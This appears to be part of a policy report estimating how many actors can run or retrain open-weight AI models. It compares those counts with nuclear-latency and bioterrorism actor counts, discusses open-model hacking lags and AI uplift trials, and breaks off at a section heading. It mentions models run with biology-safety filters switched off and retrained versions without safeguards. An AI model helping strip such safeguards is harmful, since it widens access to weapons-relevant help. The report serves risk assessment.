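| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142.0 | Not public | None, because the weights are closed |
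| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | 142.2 | 671 billion | Eight H200s at 8 bits, about $320,000 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 140.8 | About 120 billion | One H200, about $40,000 |
| February 2026 | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 144.9 | 35 billion | One gaming GPU, about $2,500 |

Running a model this capable privately was impossible for the first three months, and then required a data-centre node. Nine months later, a gaming GPU was enough, and the hardware cost had fallen 128-fold. Nearly all of that drop came from better small models, since GPU prices halving every two years would have cut the cost by only 23 percent over those nine months.

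Nine months could be too long, because an earlier small model that Epoch didn't rate may have reached the same level. It could also be too short if Qwen 3.5 Flash does worse on real work than on benchmarks.

If 30 percent of the world's 36.5 million professional developers can install unfamiliar software from a guide, as in the K3 estimate, and 40 percent of those own a suitable card or could buy one, then 4.4 million people could run a model that fits on one card. That is ten times the estimate for running K3 at useful speed. The difference is mostly due to skill, because a developer with one card doesn't have to serve a model across eight GPUs or find a rental firm. The lower price explains little of it.

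The reduction from 671 billion parameters to 35 billion is 19-fold, but matching K3 with a 40-billion-parameter model would take a 70-fold reduction from 2.8 trillion. If the size needed for a given ability keeps halving at the rate in this example, a model that runs on a gaming GPU would match K3's general ability after about 13 months, in August 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on one case, and the pace differs between abilities. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has a fifth of K3's parameters but far outscored K3 on Moonshot's exploit test within two months of K3's release.

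### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe two results of cheaper and more efficient computing. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each actor gets better performance for the same money. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then, someone with $5 could train that classifier, and someone with $1,000 could train a much better one.

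The paper then describes three hypothetical groups: large investors at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. A new ability reaches the groups in that order. By the time individuals have it, the large investors usually have a better one, so they keep their lead even as access spreads.

This model covers training and assumes that actors use only AI models they trained themselves, which doesn't hold when weights are open. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a model's parameters spreads its abilities immediately and irreversibly. Everyone who can run the model therefore gains access on the day of release, and the number of actors with access grows gradually after that.

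Both effects still apply to running models. The performance effect is clear in Epoch's data on gaming GPUs, where the GPQA-Diamond score of a model with roughly 30 billion parameters rose from 36 percent in June 2024 (Google's Gemma 2) to 74 percent in July 2025 (EXAONE 4.0). UK AISI measured something close to an access effect in hosted prices. On a set of short hacking tasks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. For the tasks that both models solved every time, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports costs of $0.28 per task for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a 45-fold difference.

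The large investors' lead protects them from business competitors more than it protects the public from misuse, because a company with the second-best model may lose its customers, while a criminal needs only a model good enough for the crime. The lead helps if defenders use the better models to protect everyone else, but Pilz and colleagues warn that this may fail where attack is easier than defence. They give the example of a toxic agent designed with a weaker model, for which even a much better protein model may not find a cure.

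### The best open model of the day

The largest open releases have grown about sixteenfold in four years, from BLOOM's 176 billion parameters in July 2022 to K3's 2.8 trillion in July 2026, and the growth has been speeding up. The parameter count grew 2.3-fold in the first two years, to 405 billion with Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It grew 2.5-fold in the next year, to a trillion with Moonshot's Kimi K2, and 2.8-fold in the year after that, to K3.

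Hardware requirements have grown much less than sixteenfold. BLOOM takes up 329 GB and K3 takes up 1,561 GB, less than five times as much, because Moonshot uses fewer bits per parameter. Each fits on one eight-GPU node of its time. Such a node rented for about $10 an hour in 2022 with a three-month commitment, and a reserved B300 node now rents for about $40 an hour. K3 needs less memory bandwidth than BLOOM. A machine must read all 329 GB of BLOOM to produce each token because BLOOM has no separate experts, compared with 137 GB for K3.

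If the largest model doubled in size again, it would no longer fit on one B300 node. A model with 5.6 trillion parameters, stored like K3, would take up 3.1 TB, so users would have to rent two nodes and make them work together. If that cut the share of developers with the skill from 3 to 2 percent and the share with the money from 50 to 35 percent, the number of capable individuals would fall from 440,000 to about 200,000. Chips with more memory could prevent this, as they did for K3.

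The best open model isn't always the largest, though. GLM-5.3, the leading open model for hacking in October, needs only one H200 node. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes Z.ai as attributing all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. Anyone who could run GLM-5.2 could therefore run GLM-5.3 without buying more hardware. A count based on the largest release can shrink even as more people gain access to leading open abilities.

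### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open and closed models are both improving, and the best open model is three to seven months behind the best closed one, according to several measurements.

| Published | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (ECI), January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (ECI), January to May 2026 | 4 months |
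| July 2026 | Hacking, by AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking, by Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The rise from three months to four is not evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the two estimates used different methods and the earlier one was more exactly 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The gap also varies a lot. For example, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 as equal to the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

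The definition of catching up affects the estimated lag more. In the May study, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up when the closed model's advantage was too small to be statistically significant. Requiring a strictly higher score would have made the lag six months. Epoch says even that may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark suits the models of a particular era.

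It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up with closed models at hacking. AISI found that the lag had narrowed from the 6–10 months seen through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* put the lag at the top of AISI's range. The two studies used different tests, and the best closed models had made an unusually large jump in April. AISI had said its results couldn't show that open models would repeat that jump.

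That jump included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper, written by Anthropic employees, argues that within five months GLM-5.3 gave the public a similar ability to build complete exploits. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but Barry's lag of six to seven months is close to the paper's figure.

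The lag gives defenders time to prepare before an ability reaches anyone with a data-centre node, and they have more time before models with that ability become small enough for a gaming GPU. A model would have to be about 19 times smaller than GLM-5.3 to fit on such a card, the same reduction as in the worked example. If the nine months in that example are typical, a gaming GPU should be able to run a model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability by about June 2027, though it could take longer if long attacks depend on skills that small models are slower to acquire.

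## How analysts count states able to build nuclear weapons

Nuclear specialists have long counted the states that have the means to build a nuclear weapon but haven't built one, a condition they call latency. Ten states have built nuclear weapons. Estimates of how many could have built them range from 5 to 69, mostly because analysts set different thresholds.

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and an enrichment plant raises the share of the rarer uranium-235. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it out. Power companies use both kinds of plant for ordinary fuel, so owning one doesn't prove a state wants weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons,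 and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear sites.

*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) lists several policy questions that depend on how close states are to building a nuclear weapon, such as how quickly Iran could make a bomb and whether disarmed states could rearm in five days or five years. The subject is topical again because of growing hostility between the nuclear powers, American allies' doubts about US protection and renewed interest in nuclear energy, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

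Latency can also benefit the state that has it. A Yugoslav general once warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that latent states were nearly 40 percent less likely than otherwise similar states to be the target of a military dispute. They caution that this correlation may not be causal.

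### Rival totals

Fuhrmann and Tkach collected earlier counts, and Sagan examined several of them in detail. Most of the analysts in the table are political scientists or engineers. The exception is Mohamed ElBaradei, who was the IAEA's director general from 1997 to 2009.

| Analyst | States | What a state needed in order to count |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Sprecher, 2010 | 5 | No weapons, and large plants that make nuclear fuel |
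| Wohlstetter and colleagues, 1977 | 9 | No weapons, and full access to fissile material |
| Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015 | 31 | An enrichment or reprocessing plant at any time from 1939 to 2012 |
| Meyer, 1984 | 34 | Ten industrial and scientific indicators, including uranium deposits |
| ElBaradei, 2004 | 40 or more | Know-how |
| Stoll, 1990s | 48 | Meyer's indicators, with uranium assumed to be available to all |
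| Hymans, 2006 | High 40s | Stoll's criteria |
| Barnaby, 2004 | Up to 69 | Any civil nuclear programme |

Meyer's count of 34 states is for 1982, and Stoll's count of 48 is for 1992. Some of the increase could be due to industrial growth, but Stoll also dropped the requirement for uranium deposits, reasoning that any state could buy uranium on the world market. Fuhrmann and Tkach attribute the sharp rise to that change.

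Analysts disagree even about when a state becomes a nuclear power. Traditionally they used its first nuclear test, but Hymans notes that many now look at earlier steps, because a state can build a devastating weapon without testing it.

Meyer couldn't measure some of the expertise directly, so he used indirect indicators. He counted a state as having enough nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years. He counted it as having enough explosives and electronics specialists if it manufactured cars, or if it assembled cars and made radios or televisions.

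These substitutes gave strange results. North Korea removed plutonium-bearing fuel from its Yongbyon reactor between 1989 and 1991, yet Stoll's model rated it incapable of building a bomb in 1992 because the country fell short on nitric acid, chemical engineers, and cars and televisions. A later version by Jo and Gartzke kept seven indicators and scored states on how many they met. In 2001 Trinidad and Tobago, which had no uranium and no reactor experience, scored higher than North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. South Africa, which had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and still held at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, also scored below the maximum.

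Adding up indicators lets a state make up for a missing essential with something irrelevant, so Trinidad, with five points, scored higher than North Korea, with four. Multiplying the conditions instead would give a state with no route to fissile material a score of zero. But multiplying doesn't help if a condition isn't necessary, such as a television industry, which North Korea evidently didn't need to build nuclear weapons. Treating Moonshot's recommended 64 accelerators as a requirement for running Kimi K3 would be the same mistake.

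### Counting the plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach avoided most of these substitutes by looking for enrichment and reprocessing plants directly. They started with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to build anything more advanced. They then searched trade journals, IAEA records and other public sources for each country. They required at least two independent sources to add a plant, and usually found five or more. They ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant. This eliminated 38 countries and left 31, ten of which went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

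The resulting list covers 241 plants and gives each one's dates, size, technology, ownership and inspection status. Two technologies on the same site count as two plants. About 40 percent were laboratory-scale, and the rest were split evenly between pilot and commercial plants. Because it lists plants individually, other researchers can apply a stricter threshold without starting again. For example, they could exclude Yugoslavia, whose plants could produce only small amounts of plutonium.

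The total of 31 states covers 73 years and includes the ten that built weapons. The number of countries with a working plant peaked at 22 in 1987, when they had 99 plants between them. The total is therefore not a count of the states that could build a bomb today. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) gives a similar historical total of 32.

The most obvious gap in the list is secret plants. Of the 31 countries, 21 built at least one plant covertly, and the list can include only the secret plants that were later exposed. Libya ran an undeclared nuclear programme from the early 1980s to the end of 2003, so a researcher compiling the same list in 1995 could easily have left it out. Fuhrmann and Tkach think any plants still missing are probably recent, which makes the list least reliable for the latest years.

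The list also gives little information about the later steps. A state with a plant must still design a weapon, build it and find a way to deliver it. A state might also obtain fissile material from somebody else without having a plant. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge that treating a single plant as enough is a strong assumption. It would overstate the capability of Algeria and Romania, which each had just one.

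### How "know-how" became "a few months"

Sagan complains that people repeat capability counts without stating their conditions. In September 2004 ElBaradei told the IAEA's general conference that, by some estimates, 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA (2004) text of the speech, he added that "if they have the required fissile material", the world was relying on their good intentions.

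Within a day, the Seattle Times' *U.N. official says 40 nations capable of making nukes* (2004) quoted the words on either side of the condition but omitted it. In 2007 the Austrian government replaced "know-how" with "technical capability". Greenpeace had gone further in 2005, stating that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months and that ElBaradei had "recently admitted" this.

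The Greenpeace version, which Sagan presents as a distortion of the speech, probably came from ElBaradei himself. In October 2003, almost a year before the speech, he told the French newspaper Le Monde that 35 to 40 states could build a bomb within "just a few months" of breaking the treaty, according to CBS News' *Dozens Have Nuke Potential*. Al Bawaba's *ElBaradei* (2003) attributes the timing to unnamed experts. Greenpeace may have quoted him fairly, but the claim was still wrong by Sagan's standard, since far fewer than 35 countries had the plants to make fissile material.

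In 2006, ElBaradei warned that there could be another 20 or 30 "virtual nuclear weapon States" if more countries built their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. Several writers then reported that 20 or 30 such states already existed.

Inflated counts affect policy. Jo and Gartzke concluded that enthusiasm for the NPT was misplaced because technology was spreading anyway, and Hymans argued that export controls were becoming less useful. Sagan replied that the apparent spread results partly from the choice of indicators. Jo and Gartzke had no measure of how nuclear knowledge spreads, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938, which rises every year regardless of what states do.

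### How long it would take

Sagan distinguishes self-sufficiency, which is whether a state could eventually build a bomb without help, from latency, which is how soon it could build one from where it is now. He doubts that self-sufficiency matters much, because every nuclear state so far has had some outside help. Even the United States drew on scientists from allied countries.

Estimates of how long a state would need to build a weapon vary about as much as the counts do. Albert Wohlstetter's team allowed one year for the nine states with access to fissile material, four years for 15 states with only a reactor, and at least six for everyone else. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues broke the project into 196 tasks and estimated 260 weeks for a crash programme starting with processed uranium ore, or 338 weeks at a normal pace. Both studies relied on American experience. Sagan thinks this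 could make their estimates too short, because new programmes may be less competent, or too long, because they may skip the careful testing that American engineers insisted on.

The American government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied programmes in many countries, including those that failed. Of 18 countries interested in enriching uranium with centrifuges, seven succeeded in producing more than a few grams, after 14 years on average. For reprocessing, 13 of 19 succeeded, after an average of ten years. These figures are the closest the field has to a measured success rate, though Sagan warns that the averages mix rich industrial countries with poor ones and that export controls have since tightened.

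Estimates of how long a state would need also depend on what it is trying to build. Outsiders often say that Japan could build a bomb in six months to a year. A Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years, but for a warhead small enough to fit on a missile, along with the reactor and larger reprocessing plant to supply it.

Politics can slow a nuclear programme more than engineering problems do. Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser kept his country's programme small partly because an ally of his main rival ran it. But a badly governed state can still make progress. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Saddam Hussein's corrupt and fearful bureaucracy had come much closer to a bomb than the CIA had estimated. Sagan concludes that no single measure of nuclear latency can work for every state.

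### Proficiency as a hidden quantity

*Introducing ν-CLEAR* (Smith and Spaniel, 2020) treats a state's nuclear proficiency as not directly observable and estimates it from what the state has done, such as building power plants or reprocessing fuel. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Examiners use the method to infer a student's ability from which questions the student got right, giving more weight to questions that separate strong students from weak ones.

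A standard version of the model is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

P is the probability that a state carries out an activity, θ is the state's proficiency, b is the difficulty of the activity, and a is how sharply the activity separates proficient states from others. If b is 0 and a is 2, a state with a proficiency of 1 has an 88 percent chance of carrying out the activity, and one with a proficiency of −1 has a 12 percent chance, so seeing the activity is strong evidence of proficiency. If a is only 0.3, the chances are 57 and 43 percent, and seeing the activity is very weak evidence.

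The model estimates a and b for every activity from the data, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that a research reactor and an enrichment plant are equally informative. It also gives each state a range instead of a single score. *Almost Nuclear* found that reprocessing and power plants were fairly noisy indicators, according to a slide summary by Martinec. An activity such as reprocessing, which produces plutonium, can be essential for a bomb and still be a poor guide to a state's general skill, particularly if a tiny laboratory counts the same as a factory.

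This improves on adding up points, but a good record on other activities can still hide the lack of an essential one. Martinec also notes that the model ignores links between activities and doesn't explicitly follow how proficiency changes over time. Because the model produces a scale, anyone who wants a count still has to decide how much proficiency is enough. *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (Ford, 2024) likewise describes latency as a continuum on which almost any reasonably sophisticated country has a place.

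### Fissile material and computing hardware

Computing hardware is the obvious counterpart to fissile material, because nobody can run a giant model without it. The two are not very similar in most other ways.

| | Building a nuclear weapon | Using Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Fissile material | Mainly skill for running it; also money, data and judgment for retraining it |
| Can outsiders see and inspect it? | Often, though many states have hidden plants | Rarely |
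| Can an actor rent it? | No | Yes, for about $1,800 a day |
| Can others copy one actor's success for nothing? | Designs, but not material | Yes, if the actor publishes the weights |
| Size of the count | 5 to 69 states | About 440,000 individuals at useful speed, and 240 organisations for retraining |

Fissile material is scarce because so few plants can make it. Fuhrmann and Tkach found 241 such plants built worldwide in 73 years. By comparison, the newest NVIDIA chips in use at the end of 2025 could have held about 300,000 copies of K3 at once. An actor also doesn't need a GPU for long. One node rented by the day could serve 365 different actors in a year, so a list of owners would miss most of the people able to use it.

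Nuclear plants are much easier to inspect than the GPUs that run AI models. At the end of 2012 about half of the world's enrichment and reprocessing plants were under international safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting for nuclear material. Enrichment also leaves physical traces. In 2003 IAEA experts were investigating particles of weapons-grade uranium in samples they had taken in Iran. By contrast, a GPU that has run K3 looks exactly like one that has edited video. Civil nuclear programmes can also make a weapons effort easier to detect. This is one reason *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* calls the old fear that they would increase the number of nuclear-armed states partly a "self-defeating prophecy".

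The nearest nuclear equivalent of hosted access is an international fuel bank, which would supply reactor fuel to states that have no enrichment plant. Both provide the product while someone else controls the equipment. A developer can't take back weights it has released, but nuclear suppliers can set conditions that apply after delivery. The UN Security Council has asked them to reserve the right to take back material and equipment from a state that leaves the NPT.

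The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and open-weight models is that a model can be copied. Libya had documents on nuclear weapon design, according to the IAEA, but never built a weapon because it still needed fissile material. Foreign help contributed to 70 of the 241 plants, but someone still had to build each one. A modified copy of K3 costs nothing to reproduce. Analysts can therefore count nuclear-capable states one by one, but for open-weight models they need to estimate separately who can make a dangerous version and who can use it.

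### Which practices transfer

The simplest practice to borrow is stating the threshold alongside the number. The estimate of 440,000 individuals assumes $5,000, a month of evenings and a rental firm willing to accept the customer. Without those conditions, people could repeat the estimate as "440,000 people can misuse the most powerful AI", just as "know-how" became "a few months".

Sagan's criticism of substitutes also applies to the K3 estimate. Like Meyer's car factories, the estimate's starting population of professional developers is easy to count but only loosely related to the skill in question. A trial with rented nodes would serve the same purpose as the Pacific Northwest figures by showing how many people who try succeed.

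Fuhrmann and Tkach's method would suit the top level best. The estimate is that about 240 organisations, out of some 2,000 companies, may be able to retrain K3. Researchers could record each company's staff, access to GPUs and published models, using the same rules about independent sources. That is 29 times as many cases as the 69 countries, but a funded team could manage it. Smith and Spaniel's model could then combine the evidence and show how uncertain each rating is. The model would work poorly for companies that publish nothing, and neither method could find a private group that rents its GPUs and keeps its work secret.

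The people who only run K3 can't be listed by name, and counting equipment owners would be misleading. The nuclear record of restraint doesn't apply to them either. At least 12 countries built enrichment or reprocessing plants for military purposes but never acquired an arsenal, because they failed, changed their minds or gave in to pressure. Ford argues that preventing proliferation now depends more on influencing governments' decisions than on denying them technology. That requires knowing which governments to influence, and nobody has a comparable list of the people who can run K3.

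## How analysts count people able to make dangerous viruses

Biosecurity analysts usually start with the number of people who hold a relevant degree and estimate what share of them have the practical skill to make a dangerous virus. Published totals range from about 5,000 to 89,000 people, partly because some analysts count only those who already have the skill, while others include people who could learn it.

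### Esvelt's two estimates

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist, gave one of these estimates to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in December 2021. Esvelt, in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, began with the more than two million people worldwide who had earned a doctorate in the life sciences or a similar field over the previous 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had any relevant laboratory training, and that one in twenty of those were practised enough to assemble a virus from published instructions:

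2 million × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000

The two million comes from international education statistics, but both fractions are guesses. If each were one in ten, the estimate would be 20,000, and if each were one in fifty, it would be 800. Esvelt added that there might be about as many technicians and students with the same skills, which would double the total.

The estimate also assumes that an attacker knows which virus could cause a pandemic, a condition people could easily omit when they repeat it. Esvelt told Congress that, as far as anyone knew, nobody then had access to such a weapon. He feared that researchers would identify a suitable virus and publish it, which would immediately give thousands of people the means to cause a pandemic. Releasing a model's weights has a similar effect on the number of people able to run it.

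About a year later, Esvelt estimated that perhaps 30,000 scientists could build a pandemic strain of influenza if they could get the DNA, according to Mother Jones' *The DNA of Deadly Pathogens Is Easy to Obtain*. The article doesn't explain the figure, but Esvelt had probably changed his starting point. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites another of his 2022 estimates, that more than 500 people with suitable skills earn doctorates in the US each year, counted over 20 years. That makes 10,000 people, or 30,000 worldwide if the US trains a third of the total. The newer figure also covers only influenza, which is easier to make than some other viruses. So the sixfold increase isn't evidence that the number of skilled people grew.

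Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would also have access to the information they needed to start a pandemic. The information they lacked was which virus to make.

### Righetti's model

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, built a more detailed model. It covers "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. The table shows the model's central values and the result of multiplying them.

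| | Laboratory biology doctorates | Science and engineering bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would also succeed in the real world | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| **Capable actors** | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
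| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Annual chance of an epidemic** | 0.117% | 0.031% | 0.005% |

The first row includes only people who could spend at least $10,000 or so on equipment. For doctorates, Righetti started with the 2,600 relevant degrees that US universities award each year. He treated the 45 year groups of working age as equivalent to only 16, because universities used to award fewer of these degrees and old skills go out of date. He then assumed that 60 percent had the money and that the world had 3.5 times as many such people as the US:

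2,600 × 16 × 0.6 × 3.5 ≈ 87,000

Righetti rounded this to 100,000, then raised it to 150,000 after checking it against private sources.

The second row is the share who could make an influenza virus if they had a proper laboratory and did not have to avoid the police. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about this share. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed. The share also depends on how long people persist. Righetti assumed that 32 percent of people who spent a month on such a project would continue for three months, and 8 percent for a year. In a survey he used, the median respondent gave people with a science bachelor's degree a 0.8 percent chance of success after three months and 7 percent after a year.

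The third row accounts for people who could do the laboratory work but would fail to get materials, set up a laboratory or avoid detection. Righetti's summary tables label these figures as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but he uses them as success rates in the detailed calculation. The share stopped is therefore 35 percent of capable people with doctorates and 74 percent of capable novices. Righetti raised the novices' success rate because a novice who succeeds in the laboratory is probably unusually able and persistent. The raised rate is 50 percent in the text but only 26 percent in the tables.

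To estimate the share who would try, Righetti looked for comparable events. He drew on an analysis by Rose Hadshar, who had compiled a database of past cases and concluded that about two plotters with science degrees might have switched to an epidemic virus. From this he derived a rate of about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Attempts to assassinate US presidents are about ten times as common. Righetti gave biologists with doctorates a higher rate than other people, partly because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed.

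### How the simulation reaches 89,000

The central values give 97,500 capable actors, but Righetti's headline figure is 89,000, with a 90 percent range from 23,000 to 405,000. His figure comes from a simulation that picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, multiplies the values for each group and adds the three groups together. The simulation does this 100,000 times, and 89,000 appears to be the median result.

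A few very high values skew the inputs, so the median can be far below the average. For example, if a group is equally likely to contain 10,000, 100,000 or a million capable people, the median is 100,000 but the average is 370,000. This probably explains why Righetti's figures for the three groups (22,000, 100,000 and 49,000) add up to 171,000. Each is well above the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, as the average of a skewed distribution would be.

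Righetti's total is higher than Esvelt's mainly because it includes people without doctorates. Their counts of people with doctorates are nearly equal, because Righetti counts about five times as many new doctorates each year as Esvelt's 500 but assumes that only a fifth of those people could succeed.

### The effect of AI help

Righetti then asked what would happen if AI became good at coaching people through laboratory work and planning attacks. He assumed that in a future trial, 11 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science could make influenza within three months with AI, compared with 1 percent without it, and that expert judges would rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

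He doubled the laboratory success rate for people with doctorates to 40 percent and raised the rate for everyone else to 1 percent. He left the third row of the table unchanged because he thought better planning would roughly cancel out the lower natural ability of the newly capable people. He also doubled the share of people without doctorates who would try, because an easier project might tempt more of them.

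| | Without AI help | With the assumed AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors, Righetti | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Capable actors, median of six experts | 75,000 | 350,000 |
| Annual risk, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Annual risk, median of six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Annual risk, median of all eleven reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |

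The number of capable actors rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people lack doctorates and are less likely to try. Much of the increase in risk comes from the assumption that intent doubles. With the central values, the AI scenario gives an annual risk of 1.1 percent, or less than 0.7 percent without that assumption.

The eleven reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. They had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning, so their broad agreement with him is weak support for them. Some of the reviewers' ranges didn't overlap.

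### Whether credentials show practical skill

The Undark article that Mother Jones republished also quotes scientists who thought Esvelt was exaggerating. The virologist Angela Rasmussen had written that there are thousands of virologists "but far fewer with these skills". Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity expert who had read Esvelt's testimony, called it all "unbelievably exaggerated". The scientists object that a degree or a set of instructions doesn't provide tacit knowledge, the know-how people get from hands-on practice.

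Even specialists disagree about how much of this knowledge a project requires. In 2016 the virologist David Evans announced that he and a colleague had made a relative of the smallpox virus. A World Health Organization report said the method hadn't required exceptional skill. Evans replied that it takes "a tremendous amount of technical skill".

The non-profit Active Site tested how far novices could get, and whether AI helped them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which had Righetti as a senior author, describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous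 biology questions switched off.

Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
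|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Forecast success rate | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they overestimated how many people would succeed both with and without it.

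The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, a core task, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, though that difference could be chance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

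The result is more informative about Righetti's AI scenario. A rough 95 percent interval for AI's effect on completing the core tasks runs from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the 10-point rise he assumed, although his imagined trial lasts three months and requires participants to make influenza from start to finish.

The 6.6 percent success rate also doesn't show that Righetti's figure of 1 percent for people with science bachelor's degrees is too low, because participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. The trial doesn't directly test Esvelt's fractions either, since he was counting experienced people with doctorates. But it does show that specialists can overestimate or underestimate how many people will succeed. The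 researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it.

### Replies to the trial

The trial's result may have more to do with the models of 2025 than with tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND analyzed the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. Hong and colleagues had noticed similar errors. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a new trial with newer models could have a very different result. But better advice might not be enough, because participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that they needed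 to see how to do things.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so it is unwise to rely on people's inexperience for security. The warning is reasonable, but most of the trial's novices did not finish within eight weeks, evidently because even basic skills were hard for them.

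AI helps novices much more on written problems than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A count based on these scores would include far more people than the laboratory results justify.

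None of this evidence measures how much AI helps people who already have some training. They are better able to notice wrong advice and already have some of the manual skills, so AI could help them more than it helped novices.

### Comparison with the open-weight count

Esvelt's calculation is almost the same as Cottier's for BLOOM. Both researchers multiplied a number of graduates by two guessed fractions, which account for most of the uncertainty, and both happened to get about 5,000.

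People who couldn't make a version of an AI model without safeguards can still use a published one, but anyone who reads published laboratory instructions still has to learn to carry them out. Mistakes also tend to show up sooner in software, so a coding agent can try again within minutes, while a laboratory experiment can take days to fail.

Active Site's trial also suggests that the test proposed earlier, in which developers would try to run Kimi K3, may need many participants. If the guess that 3 percent of developers have the skill is right, a test with 50 participants would have a 22 percent chance of producing no successes. It would take about 500 participants to expect 15 successes.

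### From capability to risk

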